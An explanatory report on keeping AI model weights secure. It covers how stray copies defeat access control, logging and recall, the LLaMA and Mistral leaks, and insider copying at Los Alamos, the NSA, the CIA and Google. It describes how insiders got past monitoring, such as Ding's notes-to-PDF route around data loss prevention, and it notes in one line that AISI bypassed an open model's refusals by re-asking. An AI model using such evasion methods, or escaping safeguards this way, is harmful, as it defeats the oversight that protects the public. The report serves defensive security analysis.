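If an employee fears that a released model will vanish, Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights removes most of her reason to make a private copy, provided she believes it. She might still worry about what would happen if the company failed. The blogger thezvi noted this limit in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* and suggested that Anthropic also arrange for others to take over the weights in that case.

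The promise is less helpful to researchers attached to a version the company never released. A checkpoint from the middle of training, or an experimental variant that three people used for a month, is unlikely to count as significant internal use. Automatic clean-up is also most likely to delete these versions.

Preserving a retired model in an archive that users can't open also doesn't let them keep talking to it. Anthropic has kept Opus 3 available to paying users of its chat service and, on request, to developers. It has not promised to do the same for every future model, because the cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of models it keeps running.

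## What one uncontrolled copy does to access limits, monitoring and recall

A lab controls access to its model weights through the server that stores them. When a researcher requests a checkpoint, the server identifies her account, checks its permissions, logs the request, and then sends the file or refuses. Because the lab runs the server, it can later change her permissions, read the log or delete the file. It can do none of this for a copy on a machine that it does not run or does not know about.

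Security engineers use the term complete mediation for the principle, listed by Saltzer and Schroeder in 1975, that a system should check every access to every object. A server that hands over a file can check only the handover, and the recipient can then open the file repeatedly without asking again. A program that runs the model and returns only its answers can check each request. RAND therefore asks labs at SL2 to gather all copies of the weights onto a limited number of monitored systems with access control, which it calls a prerequisite for many other forms of security.

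### What stops working

Closing a contractor's account stops him from getting more files from the lab's server, but it does not disable copies he already has. If he saved a checkpoint to his own laptop before the account was closed, he can still load it. The file may carry permission settings, but the laptop's operating system enforces them, and he controls the laptop. The lab can cut him off only if the copy is encrypted and needs a key that the lab can destroy.

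The lab's log will record that his account read the checkpoint on 3 March, provided he took it from the main store and not from a colleague's spare. It will record nothing after that, whether he forgot about the file or somebody used it every night to plan break-ins at banks. RAND's levels call for a record of which account opened the weights and when (SL1), storage that prevents anyone from editing such records (SL2), and limits on queries per set of credentials (SL3). All of these depend on the request passing through the lab's own systems. An investigator who finds the laptop a year later may be unable to rule out misuse, and will have to plan for it.

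Safeguards that the lab adds later do not reach the copy either. Suppose outsiders discover that a certain style of question gets the model to explain how to attack a power grid. If the lab adds a filter to its public service the same afternoon, the trick stops working there but still works on the laptop copy.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, describes the same loss for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a developer that publishes weights permanently loses the ability to monitor use, ban users, improve safeguards for everyone and withdraw the model. The model keeps its trained refusals, but AISI did not have to remove them to test DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model. AISI got past its occasional refusals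 by asking a few more times.

A stray copy inside a lab is less serious than a published model. Perhaps only one person has it, and the lab can still delete it if the security team finds it before an outsider does. The lab permanently loses control of the copy when it reaches someone the lab cannot identify or force to delete it.

A lab withdrawing a model also cannot easily tell when it has deleted every copy. If its register lists 40 copies and staff delete all 40, an unlisted copy could still exist. RAND's SL2 requires a lab either to prevent copies that break its storage rules or to search its network for them regularly, but a network search will not find a copy on a drive in a desk drawer.

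Recovering a lost device does not show whether anyone copied its data, because copying a file leaves the original intact. RAND mentions a laptop stolen from an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs that held personal data on 17.5 million veterans and serving personnel. According to a newspaper headline that RAND cites, the laptop was later recovered with its data intact, but that could not by itself prove that nobody had taken a copy.

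### How weak copies cancel out a strong store

RAND points out that a thief can still steal a model's weights if less secure copies exist, even if the system's security is otherwise comprehensive. One of its examples from outside AI is Uber, which kept backups of databases containing user data in a less secure environment that did not serve customers. Attackers exploited that environment.

A short calculation shows how large the effect can be. Let p be the chance that someone compromises a particular copy within a year. The copy then gets through the year safely with probability 1 − p. If the copies' fates are independent, the chance that all of them get through is the product of these numbers, and the chance that at least one does not is:

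P(at least one compromised) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Suppose a lab's main store has a 1% chance of being compromised in a year, and five stray copies have a 5% chance each. If these risks are independent, the chance that at least one of the six is compromised is 1 − 0.99 × 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The table shows what the lab gains from different improvements.

| Situation | Chance that at least one copy is compromised in a year |
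|---|---|
| Main store at 1%, five stray copies at 5% each | 23.4% |
| Main store made ten times safer | 22.7% |
| One stray copy deleted instead | 19.4% |
| All five stray copies deleted | 1.0% |

Making the main store ten times safer could be very expensive, and here it lowers the risk by less than one percentage point. Deleting a single forgotten checkpoint lowers it by almost six times as much. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, told VentureBeat in late 2023 that he probably spent almost half his time thinking about protecting "that one file", meaning the weights of the company's Claude model. Such effort is worthwhile only if there is just one file, or if every other copy is nearly as well protected.

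The percentages are invented, and a real lab would struggle to estimate them. It may not even know how many copies exist. The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because stray copies tend to share weaknesses. For example, all five might be on laptops with the same unpatched flaw, so an attacker who can break into one can break into the others.

If each copy's own risk stays the same, this kind of link lowers the chance that at least one leaks, because the compromises happen in the same years. That chance is 5% if every compromise is part of one shared event, and 26% if no two copies are ever compromised in the same year. Once one copy of a secret has leaked, five more leaks add little harm. With backups, only one copy has to survive, so a shared weakness makes them less useful because it can destroy them all together, as in the Daejeon fire.

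Links between copies can also raise the risk to the main store. A researcher's laptop may hold both a stray checkpoint and saved credentials for the server the checkpoint came from. Suppose an intruder who gets into any of the five stray copies has a one-in-five chance of then reaching the main store. Each stray copy then adds a route with a 1% chance of success, and the main store's risk rises from 1% to nearly 6%. This matters most when the main store holds newer models than the one on the laptop.

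### The LLaMA and Mistral leaks

RAND wrote in 2024 that at least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time had leaked irreversibly. The models were from Meta and the French company Mistral, and both developers had deliberately given the weights to people outside the company.

Meta's model was LLaMA, a family of four language models with between 7 and 65 billion weights. In early 2023 the company took applications for access and, according to Vice, normally approved researchers, government officials and members of civil society. *Runaway LLaMA* recounts that soon after applications opened, a user of the message board 4chan posted a link to the entire package. The link was a torrent, which means that people downloading the files also pass pieces of them to one another, so there is no central server that the owner can have shut down. The four models have 118 billion weights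 in total, which take up about 236 gigabytes at two bytes each and fit on a home computer's disk.

4chan users soon claimed to be running LLaMA on their own machines. Vice reported that this was the first time a major technology firm's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public. Meta did not deny the leak and defended its policy of sharing models with researchers. Fortune (2023) noted that anybody could now download the model, tamper with it and use it as they wished. Meta could have asked websites to remove links, but this would not have deleted the copies people had already downloaded.

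Meta reviewed each application, but successful applicants received the weights themselves, so Meta then had to rely on all of them to keep the files private. The leak required only one of them to pass the files on or store them carelessly. It is good evidence that a widely shared file cannot be recalled, but weaker evidence about stray copies inside a lab, because a lab has fewer staff to rely on and more control over their machines.

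In January 2024, a compressed Mistral model appeared on Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said it was leaked by an over-enthusiastic employee of a customer to whom Mistral had given early access. If he was right, the leaker had legitimate access and may have meant no harm, which makes this case closer than the LLaMA leak to that of a well-meaning insider. However, the account of the employee's motive is Mensch's alone.

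Mensch also said the leaked version carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a developer recognise its model or trace a copy to the customer responsible. A watermark does not stop anyone from running the file. He described the model as an old one that Mistral had distributed quite openly, which may be why RAND counted the case only as arguable.

### Whether a stolen model soon loses its value

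A stolen model is worth less once anyone can download one that is just as good. William Falcon, chief executive of the software company Lightning AI, told VentureBeat in 2023 that it was "too late" to worry about leaked weights because open-source developers were catching up quickly. The history of LLaMA partly supports him. In July 2023, about four months after LLaMA's weights leaked, Meta published the weights of its successor, Llama 2, so people who wanted a Meta model no longer needed the leaked one.

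Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures trends in AI, has estimated how long open-weight models take to catch up with the best models. It combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score for each model. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which no available model was significantly better. The average lag was four months, or six if the open-weight model's score had to be higher outright. Epoch had earlier found an average of three months for January 2023 to October 2025, so the lag has, if anything, grown slightly.

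The true lag may be longer. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. That would raise Epoch's main estimate to nearly eight months. The post also warns that private tests can overstate the gap if testers use outside hosting companies that make open models perform worse than they should. Epoch adds that leading labs do not always release their most capable models. Someone who copies an unreleased checkpoint therefore starts with a longer lead than these figures suggest.

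The estimates for hacking ability are similar. AISI found in mid-2026 that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For open models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that the newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it was released, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

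The objection is largely right about old copies. A forgotten checkpoint from two years ago probably gives a thief little that he could not download for free, so a security team with limited time should look for recent copies first. RAND similarly concedes that securing particular copies of a model has no value once the developer has published it.

A recent copy is more dangerous, because the four to eight months before free models catch up is long enough to do a great deal of harm. AISI describes this lag as time for defenders to prepare, when people with access to the best closed models can find and repair weaknesses before attackers get the same abilities without the safeguards. Someone who steals the weights of one of those models does not have to wait. An attack may also need only days. In another October 2026 report listed by Epoch, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser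 into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, after developers had published the fixes but before users received them. If a stolen model can do the same for harder targets, the attacks could come months before a free model catches up.

This is also why the objection is stronger for a company worried about competitors than for one worried about misuse. Clinton told VentureBeat that Anthropic was much more concerned about powerful technology reaching the wrong people than about losing intellectual property. He agreed that the open models of the time did not pose the biggest risks, which is consistent with guarding the newest closed models.

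An average lag can also understate the lag in the ability that matters. AISI's four-month figure came from short tests of separate hacking skills. AISI also used a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, getting about as far as a model released almost seven months before it. AISI treats this comparison as weaker evidence because it had fewer simulations than short tests. Even so, someone who needed the later steps would have had a reason to want the closed model.

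The objection is least convincing when a developer withdraws a model as unsafe. Suppose a lab learns in March that a model it has released gives reliable help with making a dangerous virus, and shuts it down that day. If no open model can give the same help, a copy on somebody's laptop becomes more valuable to a would-be attacker because the official service has gone. Open developers may match the model's general performance by the summer and still lack that ability, especially if they have heard about the danger and take care to avoid it. The copy would keep its value until an open model could give the same help.

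## Home copies, portable drives and stolen backups in classified work

Governments have tried to stop staff from making private copies since long before AI labs had weights to protect. The rules for classified work are strict and breaking them can be a crime, so trials and official reviews have made public the kind of detail that few companies would volunteer. Four American cases, none involving an AI model, are documented well enough to reconstruct. Two happened at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. The others happened at the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects intelligence from foreign communications and computers, and at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA).

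### Wen Ho Lee's tapes

Wen Ho Lee worked in X Division, the part of Los Alamos that designs thermonuclear weapons. In September 2000 he pleaded guilty to one felony. He admitted moving secret weapons data off the classified computer system and downloading it to a portable tape in a place he knew was not secure. In *Statement for the Record* (2000), Attorney General Reno and FBI Director Freeh gave senators the government's account of how he did it.

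Los Alamos divided its computers into partitions. Classified files belonged in the secure partition, which only people with a high-level clearance could use. The open partition required no clearance, and outsiders with a password could reach it over the internet. Scientists often ran unclassified work on the secure partition because it had more computing power, so the lab provided a machine for moving that work back to the open one. The machine was meant only for unclassified files, but users labelled the files themselves. Lee labelled classified files as unclassified and moved them to the open partition.

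Lee then needed a tape drive, but in 1993 and 1994 X Division's scientists had none and had to ask a computer specialist to make tapes for them. He instead went to an employee in another division, who showed him how to use a drive there. By 1997 the lab let users attach tape drives directly to the secure system, and he made his last tape without using the open partition. Reno and Freeh said the whole effort took nearly 40 hours over 70 days.

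A monitoring program flagged Lee's downloads in 1993, the first year he made them, but the official who knew about the alert did nothing, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Report on the Government's Handling of the Investigation and Prosecution* (2001). The program flagged an average of 180 users a week, or more than 9,000 alerts a year. The Energy Department, which owns the lab, explained that the program was new and that many scientists were moving data at the time because the lab was changing its computers. The Senate report suggested a simple filter, which was to check the alerts against the names of people already under investigation. Lee came under investigation in 1994, when the FBI began looking into his contacts with a Chinese weapons scientist.

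The FBI found the copies in March 1999 while investigating a different suspected leak. It never showed that Lee was responsible for that leak. Agents searching his office found a printed list of files, and a weapons physicist realised that the files should never have been on the open system. By then Lee had deleted most of them. He had asked the lab's help desk why deleted files were "not going away", and the staff told him how to remove the automatic backups. The help desk had also restored his account because nobody had told its staff that managers had withdrawn his access.

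Lee described the tapes as backups. He also said that three passwords protected the files and that he had passed them to nobody, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chinese Spy Case Produces Heavy Fallout, Little Else*. The change of computers in 1993 makes it believable that he feared losing files, but other evidence fits the explanation less well. He had removed the classification markings from several documents, and colleagues were ready to testify that he had no work reason to collect such complete sets of files. The lab's own archive was also good enough for experts to recover what he had deleted.

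Prosecutors alleged that Lee had meant to injure the United States. No jury decided whether he had, because prosecutors dropped the other 58 charges in return for his plea. Reno and Freeh acknowledged that the FBI had no direct evidence that Lee gave classified information to a foreign government. The judge apologised to Lee for the conditions of his nine months in jail. Experts disagreed about how sensitive the files were. A senior Los Alamos official testified that they could "change the global strategic balance". John Richter, another weapons scientist, testified that 99% of the material was unclassified, though he later limited that figure to the computer codes.

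Seven of the ten tapes that had held classified data were missing. Lee revealed during the plea negotiations that he had copied some of the tapes, so there could be 14 or more to find. The government had interviewed over 1,000 witnesses and examined more than a million computer files without learning about the copies.

### Open ports in a locked room

In 1999 the energy secretary ordered Los Alamos and similar sites to make it physically impossible to move classified data onto unclassified devices. *Selected Controls over Classified Information at the Los Alamos National Laboratory*, a report by the department's inspector general, Friedman, linked the order to a "high profile compromise" that year, evidently the Lee case. Only three laboratories carried out the order, and the department never made it part of its general policy.

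In July 2004, two classified disks were reported missing at Los Alamos, and the lab's director suspended almost all work. The Department of Energy then halted every operation that used accountable classified removable media, such as disks and portable hard drives, until each site had accounted for them. Most sites resumed within six weeks. Estimates of the cost of the shutdown at Los Alamos ranged from $121 million to $370 million.

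On 17 October 2006, police responding to a report of a fight at a trailer home in Los Alamos found portable drives holding classified files, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Los Alamos confirms data breach*. The home belonged to Jessica Quintana, 22, who had worked for a subcontractor that was scanning classified documents into a searchable archive. Her lawyer spoke of one drive and about 200 pages of paper, according to Fox News (2015), but there were at least three drives with 408 classified documents according to an insider's briefing cited in *From One Lab to Another*, by the watchdog group POGO.

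Quintana reportedly took the files home to catch up on work. If so, the copies outlasted that work, which ended when the scanning project finished in August. Friedman judged that the person responsible, whose name is blacked out in the published version, had apparently made a conscious decision to disregard security training. He described the copying itself as alleged because the FBI was still investigating when he reported.

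Friedman was more definite about the room, a vault for classified work where nobody had disabled the USB ports on the classified computers. The lab had bought lockable racks for such machines after an incident in 2002. Officials later decided that racks inside vaults could stay unlocked, reasoning that the computers in them contained no removable media. They overlooked the risk that anyone who could reach an open port could plug in a portable drive and copy files to it.

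The people in charge also tolerated shortcuts. The administrator who set up the project let workers open the racks when the computers needed resetting, although the rules prohibited it. Friedman thought colleagues might have become used to seeing the scanning worker near the machines as a result. Everyone who used the room could print from the classified network, whether or not their job required it, and the room was too noisy for anyone to have heard the printer.

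The network's security officer was responsible for about 150 users over 22 square miles and did not know that the scanning project existed. The officer had handed nearly all the checking to the administrators who ran the systems, so they were approving their own work. When Los Alamos asked its departments how common this was, about 80% replied, and 62% of the people they identified could have been in the same position.

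In the spring of 2006, engineers discussed the danger of the open ports by email, and one wrote that plugging in a recording device would be "a simple matter". They copied the emails to the federal office that oversaw the lab, but nobody produced a site-wide solution. That office had the equivalent of one and a half full-time staff to review the lab's systems, and they had no time to visit them.

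After the police found the drives, Los Alamos reported that it had collected all flash drives, secured nearly all the vulnerable ports and ordered staff to lock every classified rack. Friedman did not have time to verify these claims. Incidents continued, and the following June the chairman of a congressional committee complained that the committee had learned of another one from outsiders, according to eWeek's *Los Alamos Security Contractor Fumbles Nuclear Weapons Data*.

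### Five years of work taken home

Nghia Pho joined the NSA in 2006 as a developer in Tailored Access Operations, a unit that collected intelligence from foreign computer networks. From 2010 until March 2015, he took home highly classified material on paper and in digital form, and kept it in several places in his Maryland house. CyberScoop's *Former NSA employee sentenced to 66 months for taking home classified info* reports that the material included NSA hacking tools.

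According to the Department of Justice's *Former NSA Employee Sentenced to Over 5 Years in Federal Prison*, he had been trained to store and transport classified material, had signed numerous non-disclosure agreements, and knew he could not keep such material at home. He pleaded guilty to wilfully retaining it. Prosecutors sought eight years in prison, and in September 2018 a judge sentenced him to five and a half.

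Pho told the court that he took the material to work from home. AP's *Md. ex-NSA worker sentenced for taking secret documents home* (2018) reports that he was nearing retirement and hoped to earn a promotion. "I do not betray this country," he told the judge, according to iNFOnews' *Ex-NSA worker sentenced for taking secret documents home*. His conviction is consistent with this explanation but does not confirm it. The offence was keeping the material, so prosecutors did not have to prove that he meant harm or gave it to anyone.

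The NSA nevertheless treated the material as compromised. The US attorney in Maryland said that Pho's actions had forced the agency to abandon important initiatives "at great economic and operational cost".

Pho's case is good evidence that a trained and cleared employee might take work home for years. But the Department of Justice's announcement does not explain how investigators discovered the copies, how he got them out of the building or what the NSA changed afterwards, so the case is of little help in identifying which control failed.

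### The CIA's stolen backups

Joshua Schulte wrote hacking tools at the CIA's Center for Cyber Intelligence and for a time helped administer a server that its developers used. The Department of Justice's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Shulte Sentenced to 40 Years in Prison* describes what prosecutors proved. In March 2016 the CIA moved him to another branch after a dispute with a colleague. The next month he used his administrator powers to regain control of a project he had lost. Managers noticed, warned him and ordered that another division take over the developers' administrator privileges.

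He had already secretly opened an administrator session, which kept working after he lost his privileges. On 20 April, after the other developers had left, he used it to break into the backups and copy the centre's entire archive of tools. He then deleted hundreds of log files. He sent the archive to WikiLeaks, a website that publishes secret documents. WikiLeaks began releasing it as "Vault 7" on 7 March 2017.

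Prosecutors said Schulte wanted revenge on the CIA for its response to his earlier security breaches. He denied taking the files, so he gave the FBI no other motive. In July 2022 a jury convicted him on eight counts arising from the theft and the leak. He received a 40-year sentence in 2024. It also covered possession of child sexual abuse images, but Fortune (2024) reported that most of it was for the leak.

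The most useful document for other organisations is the CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017). Senator Ron Wyden made a redacted part of it public in 2020. It found that users of the development network shared administrator-level passwords, that removable media had no effective controls, and that old data stayed available to users indefinitely. The network also lacked monitoring of what users did, so the CIA could say only that the thief had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes.

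The network had nevertheless passed its certification and met every requirement then in force. The task force blamed a culture in which units ran their own systems outside the central IT department to work faster. It called this "shadow IT", a term researchers also use for employees' unapproved apps. In this case, though, whole units were doing it, and the agency had let them police themselves.

It is unclear how much shared passwords and open ports contributed to the theft. Prosecutors described a session that Schulte had opened himself, not a borrowed password. Removable media may have mattered more. Schneier's *Theft of CIA's "Vault Seven" Hacking Tools* quotes commentary on the trial that mentions evidence he had plugged outside discs and thumb drives into his workstation. The commentary also describes the file he copied as a backup that was already months old. The backup was still worth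 stealing because it gathered years of work in one place.

The thief probably did not get the final versions of the centre's tools, which were kept in a folder called Gold. The CIA task force concluded with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have the folder, partly because it held several terabytes, which made it harder to export. The folder was also better protected than the other files, so it is unclear how much its size mattered.

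The task force recommended closer monitoring, an officer with authority over the security of every system, and stricter limits on who could access hacking tools. The published pages do not show how many of these changes the CIA made.

### Which controls would have mattered

The table shows how long each set of copies existed before it was discovered. Quintana's range assumes she made her copies while the scanning project was running.

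| Case | Copying began | How the copies came to light | Time before discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee | 1993 | An FBI search about a different suspected leak | About six years |
| Quintana | Between September 2005 and August 2006 | A police call about a fight | Two to 13 months |
| Pho | 2010 | Not explained in the official announcement | About five years |
| Schulte | April 2016 | WikiLeaks published the files | Nearly 11 months |

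In the three cases where it is known how the copies were discovered, no control on copying exposed them. The 1993 alert about Lee could have exposed his copies if someone had looked at it. The CIA's managers caught Schulte restoring his own privileges but then failed to check whether he still had a session open.

Tolerated workarounds mattered most in Quintana's case. Her colleagues had a practical reason to open the racks, like the office workers who borrowed logins while waiting for their own. According to Los Alamos officials, locked racks would have blocked access to the ports and could have prevented the download. They would not have secured the printed pages, which required tighter limits on who could print.

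Two-person authorisation, which requires a second person to approve a sensitive action, was the obvious remedy in Lee's case. X Division had a similar safeguard when a specialist had to make the tapes. Lee avoided it by asking a helpful colleague elsewhere, and the lab later abandoned it by allowing tape drives on the secure system. For the remedy to work, the second person would have had to approve both the change of label and the transfer to tape, and to know what the files contained.

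Only Schulte targeted an official backup. When the CIA withdrew his privileges, it should have ended all his access, including any open sessions. Assigning the backups to separate administrators and storing logs where he could not delete them would have made the theft harder to carry out and easier to notice. A ban on flash drives alone might have slowed him, but an administrator can often find another way to move a file.

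The limits on removable media at Los Alamos also show how such rules weaken over time. The lab restricted tape drives in 1993, allowed them by 1997, was ordered to block the transfer of classified data in 1999, and still had open ports in many of its classified work areas in 2006. Each new restriction followed an incident, and gaps remained or reappeared as equipment and projects changed. Someone therefore has to keep checking the machines, which the reviewers at the federal office had no time to do.

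Lee, Quintana and Pho all had work-related explanations, but each was given by or for someone in legal trouble. The sample is also biased, since it includes only people who were caught. The CIA task force admitted that if Schulte had given the files to a hostile state instead of a publisher, the agency might still not have known they were gone. Other employees may have taken files home, finished their work and destroyed the copies without anyone finding out. Four prosecutions or investigations cannot show how common either kind of copying is, or how often it does harm.

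### How far the lesson carries to AI labs

The size of model weights protects an AI lab less than the comparison with documents suggests. A frontier model is easier to carry on today's portable drives than the weapons codes were on Lee's tapes. His files came to more than 800 megabytes, and each tape held 150, so he needed at least six. The four-bit version of a trillion-weight model would fill only half of a one-terabyte drive, and copying it would take about 17 minutes if the drive can write 500 megabytes a second.

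An AI lab can keep its weights on a few servers, as RAND recommends. Securing the ports on those servers is a much smaller job than the one at Los Alamos, which had more than 2,700 separate classified operations to protect. Research makes this harder because every new experiment may need another machine with access to the weights, just as the scanning project brought unapproved scanners and computers into the vault.

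Most staff at AI labs do not have security clearances. Clearances did not prevent these cases, but nobody knows how many others they prevented by excluding risky applicants or deterring people who held them. A lab that vets its staff less thoroughly has more reason to rely on technical limits, and it can threaten only milder penalties. A researcher who keeps a private checkpoint might lose her job or face a trade secrets claim, whereas Pho went to prison for keeping files at home without any finding that he had shared them.

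The clearest difference between classified work and AI research is in what counts as normal behaviour. An NSA employee who keeps top-secret files at home is breaking a rule that he and his colleagues all know. An AI researcher may work from home every day, publish some of her results and legitimately keep small models on her laptop. A colleague who sees her running a model there has no obvious reason to ask whether it is one of the few that should never have left the lab's servers.

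## Copies taken from AI and chip companies

Companies seldom publish details when an employee takes files, so most of what is known comes from lawsuits and prosecutions. The best-documented case is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer whom a San Francisco jury convicted in January 2026 of stealing trade secrets. Microsoft has acknowledged accidentally exposing staff backups. Public information about the accused engineers at xAI, Apple, Intel and OpenAI comes mainly from their accusers. These cases involve documents, code and conversations far more than model weights.

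### What Ding copied from Google

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres, and the job gave him access to confidential documents about them. He made his first upload to a personal Google Cloud account on 21 May 2022, according to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024).

The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft* describes the stolen trade secrets, which covered the chips Google designs for AI, its systems of graphics processors, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. These secrets would help a rival build the machines that train a model, but they did not include a trained model.

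Prosecutors first alleged that the case involved more than 500 files, then more than 1,000 in the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National In Relation To Alleged Plan*. They eventually counted 1,255 documents with about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that they treated only 105 of the documents as trade secrets. The "more than two thousand pages" in the announcement of the verdict probably refers to those 105 documents.

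Ding copied text from Google's documents into Apple Notes on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to Google Cloud. Engineers take notes, make PDFs and use Google Cloud every day, so a colleague who saw any one step would have had little reason to question it.

About three weeks after the first upload, a Chinese start-up called Rongshu offered him a job as chief technology officer, at roughly $14,800 a month plus a bonus and stock. He spent five months in China from late October 2022 and took part in Rongshu's investor meetings. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, to develop software for running AI supercomputers. A document he circulated there described Google's platform and included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". He did not tell Google about either company.

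On 2 December 2023 Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account. Google noticed within six days. He told its investigator that he wanted the files as evidence of his work and did not intend to leave. He also signed a statement that he had permanently deleted every copy of Google's non-public information in his possession. He did not mention the hundreds of files he had uploaded earlier, and later that month he downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer.

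Ding resigned on 26 December. Three days later, Google learned that he had presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing as its chief executive. Google locked his laptop, searched his network activity logs and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023, the first of which was 19 months old. Camera footage also showed another employee scanning Ding's badge at the office while he was in China. Prosecutors said Ding had asked a former intern to do it.

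### Why Google's monitoring missed the uploads

Google had plenty of security measures. It used data loss prevention software, which looks for sensitive data leaving approved systems and blocks or reports it. It logged file transfers to online storage, and automated tools and human analysts checked for signs of malicious activity. One tool compared the location of an employee's badge with the location of their network connection, so the badge trick could have raised an alert if Ding had also logged in from Beijing.

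The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* attributes his success partly to the notes and PDFs, which allegedly evaded the data loss prevention system. Such software may recognise a confidential document by its label, location or hash. Text pasted into a new note loses the label and location, and the new file has a different hash. The method would not work against every system, because software that compares the text itself can still find a match.

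The destination may also have helped, because many Google employees have reason to send data to Google Cloud, and a personal account there probably looks less suspicious than an unfamiliar website. In *When Trusted Access Becomes A Threat*, an analysis for the law firm BakerHostetler, McConnell (2026) similarly argues that an employee who uses his normal login and familiar, approved software can take files for months without setting off alarms designed to catch intruders.

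Google's investigators later found evidence of the uploads in the company's records. Google had a reason to search those records on 8 December, when Ding admitted moving files to a personal account, but it got a signed statement from him instead of doing a full search. A full search that day would presumably have exposed the earlier uploads before he downloaded the files to his own computer.

His explanation was believable, because an engineer might well want a record of her work for a performance review. She would give an investigator the same explanation, so the investigator cannot tell the two people apart by what they say, but can check whether the logs fit it.

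Searching everyone's history is harder. Ding's lawyers said that more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of the documents he took. If software wrongly flagged one in a thousand of those people each week, analysts would have 160 false alarms to check. The program at Los Alamos flagged 180 users a week in total. McConnell recommends combining records of unusual downloads with other signs, such as undisclosed outside business and travel that does not fit the job. Ding showed all these signs, but they are much easier to connect once investigators know his name.

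Google's monitoring caught the uploads of December 2023, but the company found the much larger set only after hearing about a public presentation in another country. Accounts that credit Google with detecting the theft therefore need some qualification, including The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*, which states that the company detected the removal of files and reported it.

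A limit on the volume of outgoing data would also have done little. Even if each of the 1,255 PDFs were a megabyte, they would total about 1.3 gigabytes, spread over nearly a year. The four-bit version of a trillion-weight model is almost 400 times larger. The case therefore shows how a lab can lose technical know-how, but not that an employee could take frontier weights in the same way.

### The verdict, the partial acquittal and the sentence

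The jury that convicted Ding of stealing trade secrets had to find that Google had taken reasonable measures to keep them secret. Prosecutors alleged that Google restricted the secrets to employees whose work required them. Ding's lawyers argued that Google's measures were not reasonable because many people had access and the confidentiality labels were confusing. Measures can meet this legal standard and still be too weak to stop a determined insider.

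The defence also argued that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents. But Judge Vince Chhabria found "overwhelming evidence" that he meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded them, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). On that finding, the uploads were not a well-meaning workaround.

The jury had also convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Judge Chhabria threw out these convictions on 20 August 2026 but left the seven trade-secret convictions in place. Prosecutors had relied on evidence from September and October 2023 that Ding planned to work with Chinese state bodies. By then he had finished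 the uploads behind the charges, and Chhabria did not think the later plans proved his earlier intent.

The difference in dates also matters for security, because someone who keeps a copy they no longer need may find a new use for it months later. An employee who keeps a file innocently could be tempted to use it when a rival offers her a job.

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, and two years of supervised release. The judge called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. The standard range was zero to six months, which he thought too low for what Ding had done, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* Prosecutors had asked for 70 months, according to the Vietnamese news site Soha's *Ăn trộm 14.000 trang tài liệu mật AI mang về Trung Quốc*, and the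 defence had asked for three months of home confinement.

Ding must also pay Google nearly $190,000. Miller (2026) gives his fine as $2,500 in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, but Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives it as $25,000.

In October 2026 Ding was appealing his conviction, and the State Department had imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. His prison term is less than a fifth of the one Nghia Pho received for keeping NSA files at home.

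### Accusations against other engineers

xAI, the company that makes the Grok chatbot, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li in August 2025. It alleged that he had copied confidential files to a personal device after accepting a job at OpenAI. According to xAI, he admitted taking files when the company confronted him. An admission that an opponent reports in a lawsuit carries less weight than one made in court, and it would not by itself show what he intended to do with them.

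Apple has accused a former engineer who now works at OpenAI of downloading at least 33 confidential files after he left Apple, according to the legal news service Law360 (Moreno, 2026). The files were on Box, an online storage service that Apple used. Apple also told the judge that he wiped a company computer before returning it and later told another former Apple employee at OpenAI to erase her device.

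If Apple is right about the downloads, the engineer still had some form of access after he left. The CIA had a similar problem when Joshua Schulte's administrator session kept working after he lost his privileges. Wiping the computer would make it harder for Apple to work out what else the engineer had kept, though some people wipe a machine to remove personal data before returning it.

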